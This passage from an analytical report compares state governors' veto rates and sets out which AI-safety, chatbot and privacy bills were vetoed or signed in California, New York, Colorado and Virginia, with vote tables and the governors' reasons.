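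MultiState puts California's veto rate at 3.31 percent. At that rate, 123 vetoes would imply about 3,700 bills, four times as many as Newsom received in 2025, so the denominator must include bills that never reached him. Nationally, MultiState gives both rates, with governors vetoing 4.4 percent of the bills sent to them in the 2025–2026 sessions and about 0.4 percent of all bills introduced.

MultiState's veto rate for Colorado, 7.98 percent, is more than double that of any other state, but it doesn't fit Axios's count and is best ignored. When Axios published its count, Polis had signed 436 bills from the 2026 session and vetoed 12, or 2.7 percent of the bills he had acted on, with a few days left to act on the rest. A rate of 7.98 percent would require 36 vetoes out of the same number of bills, or 12 vetoes out of only 150. Dividing by bills introduced would lower the rate further, since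 legislators introduce more bills than they pass. Including the 11 vetoes from 2025 doesn't explain the figure either, because 23 vetoes would be 7.98 percent of fewer than 300 bills, and Polis acted on more than that in 2026 alone.

Polis's record supports the lower rate. He signed 3,713 bills in eight years and never vetoed more than 11 in any year before 2026, so he vetoed at most 89, or about 2.3 percent of the bills he signed or vetoed.

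In New York, Hochul vetoed 140 bills outright in 2025. Legislators there pass 800 to 1,000 bills a year, so her estimated veto rate was 14 to 18 percent. Including the bills she signed only after negotiating changes raises the estimate to between 23 and 29 percent.

| Governor or group | Period | Vetoes | Bills | Veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom, California | 2025 | 123 | 917 sent | 13.4% |
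| Hochul, New York | 2025 | 140 | 800–1,000 passed | 14–18% |
| Polis, Colorado | 2026, with a few days left | 12 | 448 signed or vetoed | 2.7% |
| All governors | 2025–2026 sessions | about 820 | under 19,000 sent | 4.4% |

On these figures, Colorado falls from first place to below the national rate, and New York draws level with California. Polis vetoes few bills overall, though advocates of technology regulation see him as a governor who often vetoes theirs. At least five of his 12 vetoes in 2026 stopped new rules for technology or payments companies. Two of those five vetoed bills were clearly about technology safety, one covering driverless commercial vehicles and the other the use of AI to set prices and wages.

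### Do the Democratic trifectas contradict the research?

Even if MultiState's rates were sound, its ranking would not show that trifectas produce more vetoes, because most states are trifectas. Six of its ten highest states are trifectas, which is 15 percent of the 39 trifectas in mid-2026. The other four (Wisconsin, Kansas, Alaska and Arizona) are 36 percent of the eleven states with divided government. States with divided government were therefore more than twice as likely to make the list, as Klarner and Karch would have expected.

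The list also fits their finding on formal powers, since all ten states require a two-thirds vote to override a veto. If override rules had nothing to do with the ranking, the chance of this would be about 3 percent. This is weak evidence because of the errors in the underlying rates.

California's own history is a better test because it compares governors of the same state. The average veto rate there over 42 years was 17.4 percent, according to Capitol Weekly's *Capitol Briefs*, which drew on Micheli's data. The highest rate, 35 percent, came under Arnold Schwarzenegger, a Republican facing a Democratic legislature. The lowest, 1 percent, came during Jerry Brown's first period as governor, when Democrats controlled both branches. Newsom's 14 percent is below the state's average, though high compared with other states.

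California's governors veto many bills even when one party controls the government, and more when control is divided. This gives some support to Herzik and Wiggins, who wanted researchers to study each state's politics. Rogers (2018) found that California, Maryland, Maine and New York had by far the largest share of all vetoes over the previous several years. For most of that time, California was the only trifecta among them. Maryland and Maine have since become Democratic trifectas, and neither is in MultiState's top ten. The comparison is loose because Rogers counted vetoes and MultiState ranked veto rates, but it also fits the finding that governors veto more under divided government.

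One reason California's Democratic governors veto so many Democratic bills may be the number they receive. Newsom vetoed between 14.5 and 16.5 percent of bills in the four years when legislators sent him more than 1,000, and between 7.9 and 13.4 percent in the three years when they sent fewer. Seven years is a small sample, and two of the years with fewer bills fell in the pandemic, but a legislature that passes more bills probably passes more that the governor's staff haven't had time to negotiate.

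Governors also veto bills because of their cost to the state. CalMatters found that in 2025 Newsom vetoed four bills by Senator Anna Caballero, a fellow Democrat, with nearly the same sentence each time. One would have exempted hydrogen fuel from sales tax, and the others would have offered tax credits for medical equipment, grants for carbon dioxide removal and incentives for biomass power. He also signed ten of her bills that year, so the vetoes were unlikely to be personal. Vetoes like these are weak evidence of how a governor will treat a bill that costs the state almost nothing but puts duties on technology companies.

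The number of ambitious bills probably matters too. Legislators in a trifecta have more reason to send the governor a far-reaching bill because they can hope for a signature, while those facing an opposing governor may drop it unless they can override a veto or want to provoke one. None of the general studies measures a bill's ambition, so this explanation remains a guess. A few unusual governors have a clearer effect. MultiState found that five states account for about three-quarters of all vetoes. Newsom and Hochul vetoed 263 bills in 2025, roughly a third of the national total for the 2025–2026 sessions, so two governors can substantially change the average for Democratic trifectas.

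Party control also affects what happens after a veto. In Kansas, Republican legislators overrode about two-thirds of the vetoes by their Democratic governor, Laura Kelly. Of the ten states in MultiState's ranking, only Kansas and Oklahoma had any successful overrides. *The Influence of Governors on Veto Override Attempts* (Wilkins and Young, 2002) found that governors have more influence over the override votes of their own party's legislators than over those of the opposition, even when the legislators' views on the policy are similar.

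In California, nearly all of the 189 bills that Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed with more than two-thirds of the vote (CalMatters, 2024), but the legislature did not try to override any of the vetoes. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at Berkeley, attributed this to party loyalty and to legislators' concern that a governor they override may veto more of their bills.

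## Which AI bills have governors vetoed, and which have they signed?

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from AI, but signed 17 other AI bills that season, according to *A delicate balance*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters. Vetoes of AI bills are exceptions even in California, so explaining them requires comparing the vetoed bills with the ones governors accepted. The record below covers eight vetoed bills from four states and six bills on similar subjects that Newsom signed.

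| Bill | Main requirement | Final votes | Governor's act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety protocols, shutdown ability and audits for the largest AI models | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | Newsom vetoed, Sept. 29, 2024 |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Duty of care against discrimination by AI in hiring, lending and other major decisions | House 52–46, Senate 21–19 | Youngkin vetoed, March 24, 2025 |
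| California SB 7 | Notices to workers and limits on automated discipline and firing | Assembly 45–17, Senate 28–9 | Newsom vetoed, Oct. 13, 2025 |
| California AB 1064 | No companion chatbots for children if certain harms are foreseeable | Assembly 60–8, Senate 31–6 | Newsom vetoed, Oct. 13, 2025 |
| California SB 771 | Liability for social media algorithms that promote content violating civil rights laws | Passed both chambers | Newsom vetoed by Oct. 15, 2025 |
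| California SB 11 | Legal warning on tools that can make deepfakes of real people | Passed both chambers | Newsom vetoed by Oct. 15, 2025 |
| Colorado bill on AI-set prices and wages | Limits on using AI and other data to set prices and wages | Passed both chambers | Polis vetoed after the 2026 session |
| New York A3411 | Accuracy warning on every generative AI system | Nearly unanimous | Hochul vetoed, Nov. 20, 2026 |
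| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports from large frontier developers | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 | Newsom signed, Sept. 29, 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Disclosures and self-harm protocols for companion chatbots | Assembly 59–1, Senate 33–3 | Newsom signed, Oct. 13, 2025 |
| California SB 1119 | Independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots | Passed both chambers | Newsom signed, Sept. 10, 2026 |
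| California SB 947 | No discipline or firing by an automated system alone | Passed both chambers | Newsom signed, Sept. 30, 2026 |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | State-recognized system of independent AI audits | Passed both chambers | Newsom signed by Sept. 30, 2026 |

The California votes come mostly from legislative histories that tracking services republish. Plural Policy's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* covers AB 1064, and its *Employment* covers SB 7. LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence models* covers SB 53, and its *Companion chatbots* covers SB 243. The nonprofit Virginia Public Access Project tracked the Virginia bill in *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties*. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) covers the 2026 signings.

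Newsom vetoed prominent technology bills in 2025 at a higher rate than bills overall, though this could be chance. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) reviewed the year's major technology bills in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. They list 19 that Newsom signed and six that he vetoed, a veto rate of 24 percent, compared with 13.4 percent for all the bills he received that year. If each of the 25 bills had a 13.4 percent chance of being vetoed, six or more vetoes would occur about one time in nine. EPIC chose which bills to count as major, and its list includes bills on drivers' unions and data centers' water use.

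None of the eight vetoes in the table comes from a Republican trifecta. Glenn Youngkin of Virginia is the only Republican among the four governors who issued them, and he faced a Democratic legislature. Republican legislatures may send their governors few such bills. Andrews (2025), in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*, counted only three states that had passed AI governance bills in 2024, and Utah was the only one with a Republican legislature. Without a count of the AI bills that reached governors in Republican trifectas, the lack of vetoes there is weak evidence of how those governors treat such bills.

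### Where the sources disagree

Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI disasters* gives the Assembly vote on SB 1047 as 41–9, while the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives it as 48–16. The lower figure is probably an early count, since 41 is the smallest possible majority in the 80-member Assembly. Similarly, a Senate floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025) gives the Assembly vote on SB 53 as 45–7, with a note that the roll call was not yet available. The final count for the same day was 59–7.

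Virginia's House first passed HB 2094 by 51–47 on February 4, 2025, the four-vote margin that Andrews reported. After the Senate amended the bill, the House approved the final text by 52–46.

SB 243 takes effect on January 1, 2026, under California's general rule for new statutes, except for the annual reports that chatbot operators must send to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which begin on July 1, 2027 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Williams and Tobin-Miyaji give the later date for the whole law.

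AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, was probably not vetoed in 2025, although one online tracker lists it as vetoed. It is not among the six vetoes that Williams and Tobin-Miyaji describe, though it would have been an obvious one to include. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Summary* (2025) for October 13, when Newsom vetoed AB 1064 and 20 other Assembly bills, doesn't list it either. Legislators held several technology bills over to 2026, the second year of the two-year session, which could explain why a tracker would show AB 1018 as stopped.

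### SB 1047: limits on the largest models

SB 1047 would have applied to AI models above set thresholds for the cost and amount of computation used in training. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model created an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, and could not have released it if it did.

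From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. They would have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance and report each safety incident. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer planned to train a covered model. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen regulations, updated every year, on which models the law covered. The attorney general could have sued violators.

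Legislators had already softened the bill by then. An earlier version would have made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury and created a Frontier Model Division that could charge them fees. The final version dropped the division and replaced the certificate with an ordinary statement. It also narrowed the test for releasing a model from a risk that it "can" cause critical harm to a risk that it "will". Legislators toughened at least one provision, moving the first annual audit from 2028 to 2026. In terms of veto bargaining, they had made concessions, but the bill was still stricter than the governor would accept.

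In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size. It would have imposed strict standards on large models even when they were used for basic tasks, and none on small models used in dangerous ways. He agreed with the bill's aim and accepted that California might have to act alone.

The size threshold alone can't explain the veto, because SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also applies only to the developers of the largest models. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both bills. SB 53 requires these developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and to give that office confidential summaries of some risk assessments. It also protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require a shutdown capability or annual audits, ban the release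 of any models, or create a new board. Late amendments cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

Newsom had also asked for a law that could keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 was arguably better suited to this, since its regulations would have changed the definition of a covered model every year. SB 53 only directs the state's technology department to recommend updates annually (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Any change to the law itself goes back to the legislature, and therefore to the governor, which makes SB 53 less adaptable than SB 1047 but safer for a governor who worries about what a regulator might do.

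### HB 2094: discrimination by automated decisions

Virginia's governor vetoed HB 2094, which would have made Virginia the second state, after Colorado, with a general law against discrimination by AI systems (Quinlan, *Virginia governor vetoes AI discrimination bill that would have protected consumers*). The bill covered systems used for decisions in nine areas, including jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and parole.

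The bill set duties for the developers of these systems and the organizations using them, which it called deployers. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination and give deployers documentation of each system's limits and known risks. Deployers would have needed a risk management policy and an impact assessment before using a system, and would have had to tell people that they were dealing with AI. Anyone who received an adverse decision that drew on outside data about them would have been entitled to the main reasons for it, a chance to correct the data, and an appeal.

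Several definitions limited who would have had to comply. The Senate committee's draft of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025) covered a system only if it was intended to make one of the nine kinds of decision by itself or to be the "principal basis" for it, meaning that no human reviewed or meaningfully considered its output. The draft would have covered a landlord whose software rejected applicants automatically, but probably not one who gave real thought to the software's score before deciding.

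The draft also excluded 19 kinds of technology and exempted many banks, insurers and health care providers overseen by other regulators. WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor's Signature in Virginia* (2025) described the bill as narrower and friendlier to business than Colorado's law. The draft's treatment of job applicants was odd, because it listed access to employment among the covered decisions but did not count a person acting in an employment context as a consumer.

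Only the attorney general could have enforced the law. The penalty would have been up to $1,000 per violation, or between $1,000 and $10,000 if it was willful, and companies that found and fixed a violation within 45 days would have had a defense. Under the draft, companies following a recognized standard, such as the federal government's voluntary AI risk framework, would have been presumed to meet the related requirements.

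These concessions did not satisfy Youngkin. In the Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025), he called the framework rigid and especially hard on small firms without legal departments. The concessions also lost the bill support among consumer groups. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) reported that these groups had opposed it because of its loopholes.

Youngkin vetoed the bill outright, although, as Andrews noted, he could have returned it with amendments. An override was unlikely because it needed two-thirds and the bill had won 53 percent of the House votes cast. The House sustained the veto on April 2. Of the eight vetoes, this one is the easiest to explain without looking at the bill's text, because a Republican governor rejected a business regulation that a Democratic legislature had passed by a few votes. It is therefore weak evidence about which design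 features governors dislike.

### AB 1064 and SB 243: two chatbot bills on the same day

Newsom's decisions on October 13, 2025, to veto AB 1064 and sign SB 243 are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Democrats introduced both bills, and both passed by wide margins. Both regulated companion chatbots, AI systems that simulate a continuing relationship with the user, and both let people sue.

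AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, would have prohibited anyone from making a companion chatbot available to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, offering mental health therapy, and engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Companies would have had to rule out these outputs in advance. Because language models can produce unexpected text, some companies might have found it safer to exclude children altogether. Newsom vetoed the bill for roughly that reason, saying it might lead to a total ban on minors using the chatbots.

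SB 243 requires chatbot operators to take certain precautions. An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, publish details of the protocol, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. It must also tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. A company can meet these duties even if its chatbot sometimes says something harmful.

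The definition in SB 243 is also narrow. It leaves out customer service bots, productivity tools, most video game characters and simple voice assistants.

AB 1064 began as a much broader bill. As introduced, it would also have banned social scoring systems and some facial recognition for children, and required developers to classify their systems by potential harm to children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Legislators amended it six times. The Assembly vote went from 59–12 in June to 60–8 in September, so the changes won over some opponents there but not the governor.

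The milder alternative, SB 243, probably mattered as much as the text of AB 1064. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, described the two bills as dueling proposals. With SB 243 on his desk, Newsom could veto the stricter bill and still point to a law he had signed on a subject that alarmed parents. In the bargaining model, the legislature had made him two offers at once, and he could choose the one closer to his own position.

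If that explanation is right, a strict bill is more likely to be vetoed when a weaker one on the same subject reaches the governor with it, though one pair of bills can't establish this. The following year, Newsom signed SB 1119, which adds independent safety audits and other protections for minors to the duties in SB 243, so he was willing to go further than the weaker law.

### Which design features separate the two groups?

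Most of the features that lawyers and lobbyists commonly expect to lead to a veto, such as a private right of action or an outright prohibition, occur in both vetoed and signed bills.

| Feature | Vetoed bills | Signed bills |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids a practice | SB 7, Colorado bill | SB 947 |
| Relies mainly on warnings, disclosure or reporting | SB 11, A3411 | SB 53, SB 243 |
| Requires or sets up independent audits | SB 1047 | SB 1119, AB 1405, SB 813 |
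| Lets harmed people sue | AB 1064, SB 11 | SB 243, SB 1119 |
| Leaves enforcement to officials | SB 1047, HB 2094, SB 7, A3411 | SB 53, SB 947, AB 1405, SB 813 |

**Prohibitions and disclosure.** Newsom does not object to prohibitions in general, since he signed SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. He had vetoed the same prohibition a year earlier in SB 7, but that bill would also have required employers to notify workers before and after using such a system, keep a list of the systems in use, and give workers a copy of their own data on request. Newsom criticized the notice requirements as well as the breadth of the bill's restrictions.

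Governors have also vetoed mild disclosure rules. California's SB 11 would have made companies warn users of deepfake tools that misusing another person's likeness could bring civil or criminal liability. Newsom doubted that a warning would stop anyone, but in the same season he signed AB 56, which requires social media platforms to show a health warning. New York's accuracy warning was about as light a requirement as a technology safety bill can impose, and some chatbots, such as ChatGPT, already displayed one. Assemblymember Clyde Vanel, a sponsor of the bill, told Campbell that he thought he had worked out flexible wording with the industry.

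Governors have most consistently refused a narrower kind of prohibition, one that keeps a product off the market because of what it might do. SB 1047 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and AB 1064 would have kept many chatbots from children. Hochul made the removal of a release ban a condition of signing New York's RAISE Act. SB 947 also contains a prohibition, but an employer can comply by having a person make the decision, while a developer who can't show that a model is safe enough has no such easy option. Three cases and two governors are not many, but none of the descriptions of the signed bills mentions a rule of this kind.

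Newsom, Hochul and Polis all complained that bills they vetoed covered too much. Polis wrote that Colorado's bill on prices and wages would "capture innocuous uses of technology", Axios reported. California's AB 325, which Newsom signed in 2025, addresses a related problem much more narrowly. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. A business that sets its own prices with its own software would not violate it.

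Breadth seems to separate vetoed bills from signed ones better than most features. SB 243 and SB 1119 cover one kind of product, and SB 947 covers two kinds of employment decision. HB 2094 covered nine kinds of decision across the economy, and A3411 covered every generative AI system. Exceptions include SB 11, which was narrow but vetoed, and AB 316, which Newsom signed in 2025 even though it applies to any business that develops, modifies or uses AI. AB 316 bars those businesses from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

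Breadth is also hard to measure. If a researcher codes a bill as broad because the veto message called it broad, the feature will predict vetoes perfectly without explaining them. Opponents of SB 947 also called its definitions overly broad, and Newsom signed it. Consumer advocates thought HB 2094 was too narrow, while Youngkin thought its burdens were too great. A usable measure would have to come from the bill's text alone, such as the number of industries or types of decision covered, and be coded by someone who didn't know the outcome.

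Two of the six signed bills let harmed people sue, and so would two of the six vetoed bills whose enforcement provisions are clear from the sources. The signed SB 243 is in some ways more generous to plaintiffs than the vetoed AB 1064. Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue and recover at least $1,000 per violation, while AB 1064 would have allowed suits only on behalf of a child who had suffered actual harm. The two bills differ in what conduct makes a company liable, and under SB 243 a company can avoid liability by following a list of precautions.

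The two bills also differ in what officials can sue over. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general hold developers liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). SB 53 penalizes developers that fail to publish or report what the law requires, or to follow their own framework.

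Newsom's other decisions don't fit a general dislike of liability. Besides AB 316, he signed AB 621, which raised damages for deepfake pornography. But he vetoed SB 771, which would have fined social media platforms up to $1 million for using algorithms to promote content that violated civil rights and hate crime laws. That bill raised harder legal questions than the others, since the industry had threatened to sue over free speech and the federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts.

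The state budget is not among the reported reasons for the eight vetoes, although Newsom often vetoes other bills because of their cost. SB 1047 would have created a new board, but its most expensive item was probably CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. The legislature made CalCompute conditional on later funding, and SB 53 contains the same plan with the same condition. Cost to the state therefore does little to explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. The other bills mostly put the expense on companies.

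Governors cited some form of overlap with existing rules in half of the vetoes. Newsom pointed to new state privacy regulations on automated decisions when he vetoed SB 7, to civil rights laws when he vetoed SB 771, and to SB 243 when he vetoed AB 1064. Youngkin said Virginia already had laws on discrimination and privacy.

Overlap with existing law did not stop some later bills, however. Newsom signed SB 947 a year after telling legislators to see how the privacy regulations worked before passing a law on the subject. SB 1119 regulates the same products as SB 243, which became law only a year earlier. Overlap may therefore be mainly a reason to delay, at least in California. Governors can also cite it against almost any bill, because some general law on fraud, discrimination or negligence nearly always applies already.

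### How much support the bills had

Legislative support was only loosely related to whether governors signed or vetoed these bills. In the Assembly, the vetoed bills received 75 percent (SB 1047), 73 percent (SB 7) and 88 percent (AB 1064) of the votes cast. The signed bills had slightly more support, with 89 percent for SB 53 and 98 percent for SB 243. In the Senate, however, AB 1064 received 84 percent and SB 53 only 78 percent. A3411 was vetoed even though it passed almost unanimously.

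These percentages count only members who voted, but a veto override in California takes two-thirds of all members (54 in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate). In the Assembly, SB 1047 fell six votes short of that threshold and SB 7 fell nine short. AB 1064 had enough votes in both chambers, with 60 in the Assembly and 31 in the Senate, so the same members could have overridden Newsom's veto. But the Assembly struck the bill from its file on January 22, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*.

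## What happened to privacy bills and autonomous vehicle bills?

State legislators were writing privacy and driverless vehicle bills well before chatbots became a political issue, so several vetoed bills have already come back to governors for a second decision. When a bill comes back changed, the changes are evidence of what the governor objected to.

### The privacy laws that governors signed

A comprehensive privacy law sets rules for personal data across most of the economy instead of in a single field. California passed the first in 2018 (MultiState, 2024), and nineteen states had one by the end of 2024. Under a typical law, consumers can see and delete the data a company holds about them and tell it to stop selling the data. Many states also require companies to get consent before using sensitive data, such as health information.

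Governors of both parties signed these privacy laws, including Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat. In Rhode Island, Governor Dan McKee let the 2024 law take effect without signing it. None of the nineteen laws gives consumers a general right to sue. California's law lets them sue only after certain data breaches, and in the other states officials, usually the attorney general, enforce the law.

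Disputes over the right to sue helped kill comprehensive privacy bills in the Washington and Florida legislatures, so few governors ever had to decide on the provision. The veto record therefore understates opposition to it.

| Vetoed privacy bill | Main rule | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont H.121 | Comprehensive law with a limited right to sue | Override vote: House 128–17, Senate 14–15 | Scott vetoed, June 2024; override failed |
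| California bill on minors' data | No sale of a minor's data without consent | Passed both chambers | Newsom vetoed, Sept. 2024 |
| California AB 3048 | Opt-out setting in browsers and phone operating systems | Assembly 59–12, Senate 31–7 | Newsom vetoed, Sept. 20, 2024 |
| California SB 274 | 60-day limit on police license plate data | Assembly 41–29, Senate 28–6 | Newsom vetoed, Oct. 1, 2025 |
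| New York health data bill | Strict consent rules for health data | Passed both chambers | Hochul vetoed, Dec. 2025 |
| California AB 1542 | No sale or sharing of sensitive data | Assembly 44–19, Senate 31–4 | Newsom vetoed, Sept. 27, 2026 |

### Vermont's right to sue

Governor Phil Scott of Vermont, a Republican, was one of the few governors who had to decide on a right to sue. H.121, which a Democratic legislature passed in 2024, would have limited how much data companies could collect, set design rules for online products that children use, and let consumers sue data brokers and the largest holders of data over some violations.

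Scott vetoed the bill on June 13, 2024. He objected mainly that the right to sue would make Vermont an outlier and more hostile to business than other states. He also thought the bill would burden smaller companies, and that its section on children could lead to the kind of lawsuit California was then fighting over a similar law. He recommended a bill closer to Connecticut's privacy law, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

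Four days later the House voted 128–17 to override the veto, but the Senate voted 14–15, well short of the required two-thirds. Senate support for this bill had weakened. A general reluctance to defy Scott doesn't fully explain the vote, because legislators overrode several of his other vetoes the same day. In the bargaining model's terms, the decisive senator was closer to Scott's position than to the House's.

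Scott's concern about the children's section had some basis. California repealed and replaced its own children's design law in 2026, and the new version drops the data protection assessments that a federal appeals court had found unconstitutional, according to *California Legislation* (2026), a review of that year's session by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Despite his concern, Scott signed a children's design law in 2025, so that part of H.121 became law within about a year, once legislators had separated it from the rest.

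### An opt-out signal, refused and then accepted

Californians have a legal right to tell a business to stop selling their data, but they have to tell each business separately. With an opt-out preference signal, the user turns on one setting, and the browser or phone automatically sends the request to every site or service the user visits.

AB 3048 would have prohibited companies from making a browser without such a setting. The same prohibition would have applied to phone operating systems six months after the state's privacy agency issued technical rules. According to CalMatters' *AB 3048*, legislators' concessions before the final vote included a later start date, an exception for anything federal law prohibits, and the six-month delay for phones. The privacy agency and the browser company Brave supported the bill, while advertisers and the state Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

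Both chambers passed AB 3048 with more votes than they would have needed to override a veto, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 20, 2024. He objected only to the requirement for phones (Office of the Governor of California, *AB 3048 Veto Message*, 2024). He wrote that no major phone operating system offered the setting the bill would have required, while most browsers had it built in or could add it through a plug-in. He wanted developers to work out the design before regulators did.

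By that reasoning, a mandate is acceptable only where most of the market already complies. Legislators could also see from it exactly what to remove. Their 2025 bill, AB 566, covered only browsers, and Newsom signed it. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It doesn't cover the data that phone apps collect. Covering that data was the larger change in AB 3048.

Newsom has accepted some mandates on operating systems. In 2025 he also signed AB 1043, which will require devices to ask for a user's age at setup and pass an age range to apps, according to Williams and Tobin-Miyaji. In 2026 he signed AB 2561, which bars an operating system from overriding a user's privacy setting without consent. AB 1043 could appeal to concern about children, and AB 2561 protects choices that a system already offers its users. Either feature may have made a mandate easier for Newsom to accept than it was in 2024,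 or his view may have changed since then.

### License plates and police

Some privacy bills restrict the government instead of companies. Automated license plate readers are cameras that photograph passing cars and record the time and place, which lets police reconstruct a driver's movements. SB 274 would have required public agencies to delete most of this data after 60 days, limited how they could use and share it, and had the state's Department of Justice audit them at random. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji call the bill AB 274, but it is SB 274 in the official record.

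Supporters had evidence of misuse. California officers had violated state law more than 100 times by sharing license plate data with federal and out-of-state authorities, according to reporting that Williams and Tobin-Miyaji cite. The week of the veto, Route Fifty's *Newsom just vetoed a bill to regulate license plate readers* (2025) described records in which Riverside County sheriff's deputies had apparently failed to document why they were tracking certain cars.

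The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), an official compilation, includes Newsom's reasons. He wrote that detectives on a cold case might not know they needed the data until after the 60 days, and that limits on sharing could slow the pursuit of a suspect who crosses jurisdictions. He added that the bill would stop police from using the data to find missing people, and that the state had not budgeted for the audits.

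The missing-persons problem looks like a drafting error that one more exception would have fixed. The disagreement over 60 days was harder to settle because a longer period would have helped with cold cases but weakened the protection. The bill also had the least support of any privacy bill in the table, with 41 votes in the Assembly, the smallest possible majority, according to the California Legislature. The veto became final on March 2, 2026 (LegiScan's *CA SB274*).

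Newsom was willing to put some duties on police in the same season. He signed SB 524, which requires officers to disclose when AI has written any part of a report and to keep the first AI draft. SB 274, by contrast, would have required police to destroy some records.

### A ban on selling sensitive data

AB 1542 would have barred businesses from selling or sharing sensitive personal information, which under California law includes precise location, immigration status, health, religion and the contents of private messages. Under current law, a business may sell this data until the consumer tells it to stop.

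Supporters argued that nobody can realistically opt out of a market this large. They cited a 2023 Consumer Reports study of 709 people, in which an average of 2,230 companies had shared data about each participant. A business coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce replied that the bill would forbid companies from sharing data even when the customer wanted them to, for example to send a car's location after a crash. CalMatters reproduces both arguments.

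The coalition was writing about the bill as introduced in January 2026. Legislators later added an exception for some uses of Social Security numbers by commercial credit agencies. They also made the ban subject to an existing rule that a business is not selling or sharing data if the consumer directs it to disclose the data. That partly answers the crash example.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 27, 2026, saying that a "categorical ban" went too far and that he worried consumers would lose their part in the decision. These objections fit the January version of the bill better than the final one. He also objected to the cost of enforcing such a broad law. His closing paragraph on the state's finances repeats, almost word for word, the one in his 2025 cost vetoes, including his veto of SB 274, so it is weak evidence of why he vetoed this bill.

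Newsom signed AB 883 on the same day, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues legislative update 9.27.2026* (2026). The bill makes data brokers check for deletion requests every 30 days instead of 45 and gives judges and elected officials faster removal of their data. Frankfurt Kurnit reviewed thirteen privacy, AI and advertising bills from the session, and AB 1542 was the only one that Newsom vetoed. However, the firm chose which bills to cover and left out at least one other that he vetoed, a bill against secretly recording people in places such as changing rooms and doctors' offices, described in ABC News' *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (2026).

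### What separates the two groups of privacy bills?

A right to sue doesn't explain the California vetoes, although Scott named it as a reason for his veto and nearly all the comprehensive privacy laws lack a broad one. AB 3048 and AB 1542 would both have amended the state's main privacy act, which lets people sue only over data breaches and otherwise leaves enforcement to officials. Newsom also signed AB 45 in 2025, a health privacy law with a limited right to sue. He does seem to favor limiting lawsuits when legislators propose it, since in 2026 he signed SB 690, which ends one kind of private suit over website tracking and leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

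Whether a bill bans something does not alone explain the vetoes either. AB 45 forbids selling the location data of people at family planning centers, except as needed to provide a service they asked for. In 2024 Newsom signed AB 1971, which stops the administrators of national standardized tests from selling student data (IAPP's *California Privacy and AI Legislation Tracker*). AB 1542 applied much the same ban to every business covered by the privacy act.

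The number of businesses a bill affects fits these outcomes better, as it did for AI bills. Newsom has signed three laws in four years that add duties for data brokers, an industry that few voters know and that has little public sympathy. He cited one of them, SB 362 of 2023, to show that he cared about privacy when he vetoed AB 3048. Another, SB 361 of 2025, makes brokers disclose whether they have shared data with foreign governments or AI companies, according to Tech Policy Press. The plate reader bill is again an exception, because it covered only public agencies.

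A broad privacy bill can still become law outside California. According to Consumer Reports' *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data*, Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey and Virginia enacted bans or heavy restrictions on selling certain sensitive data in 2026, and Maryland and Oregon had done so earlier. California's bill may have gone further than some of these laws, since it covered every category of sensitive data in the state's law. Even so, other governors accepted the kind of rules that Newsom called a step too far, so a forecast based only on a bill's text would have missed the difference in outcomes.

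### Human drivers in driverless trucks

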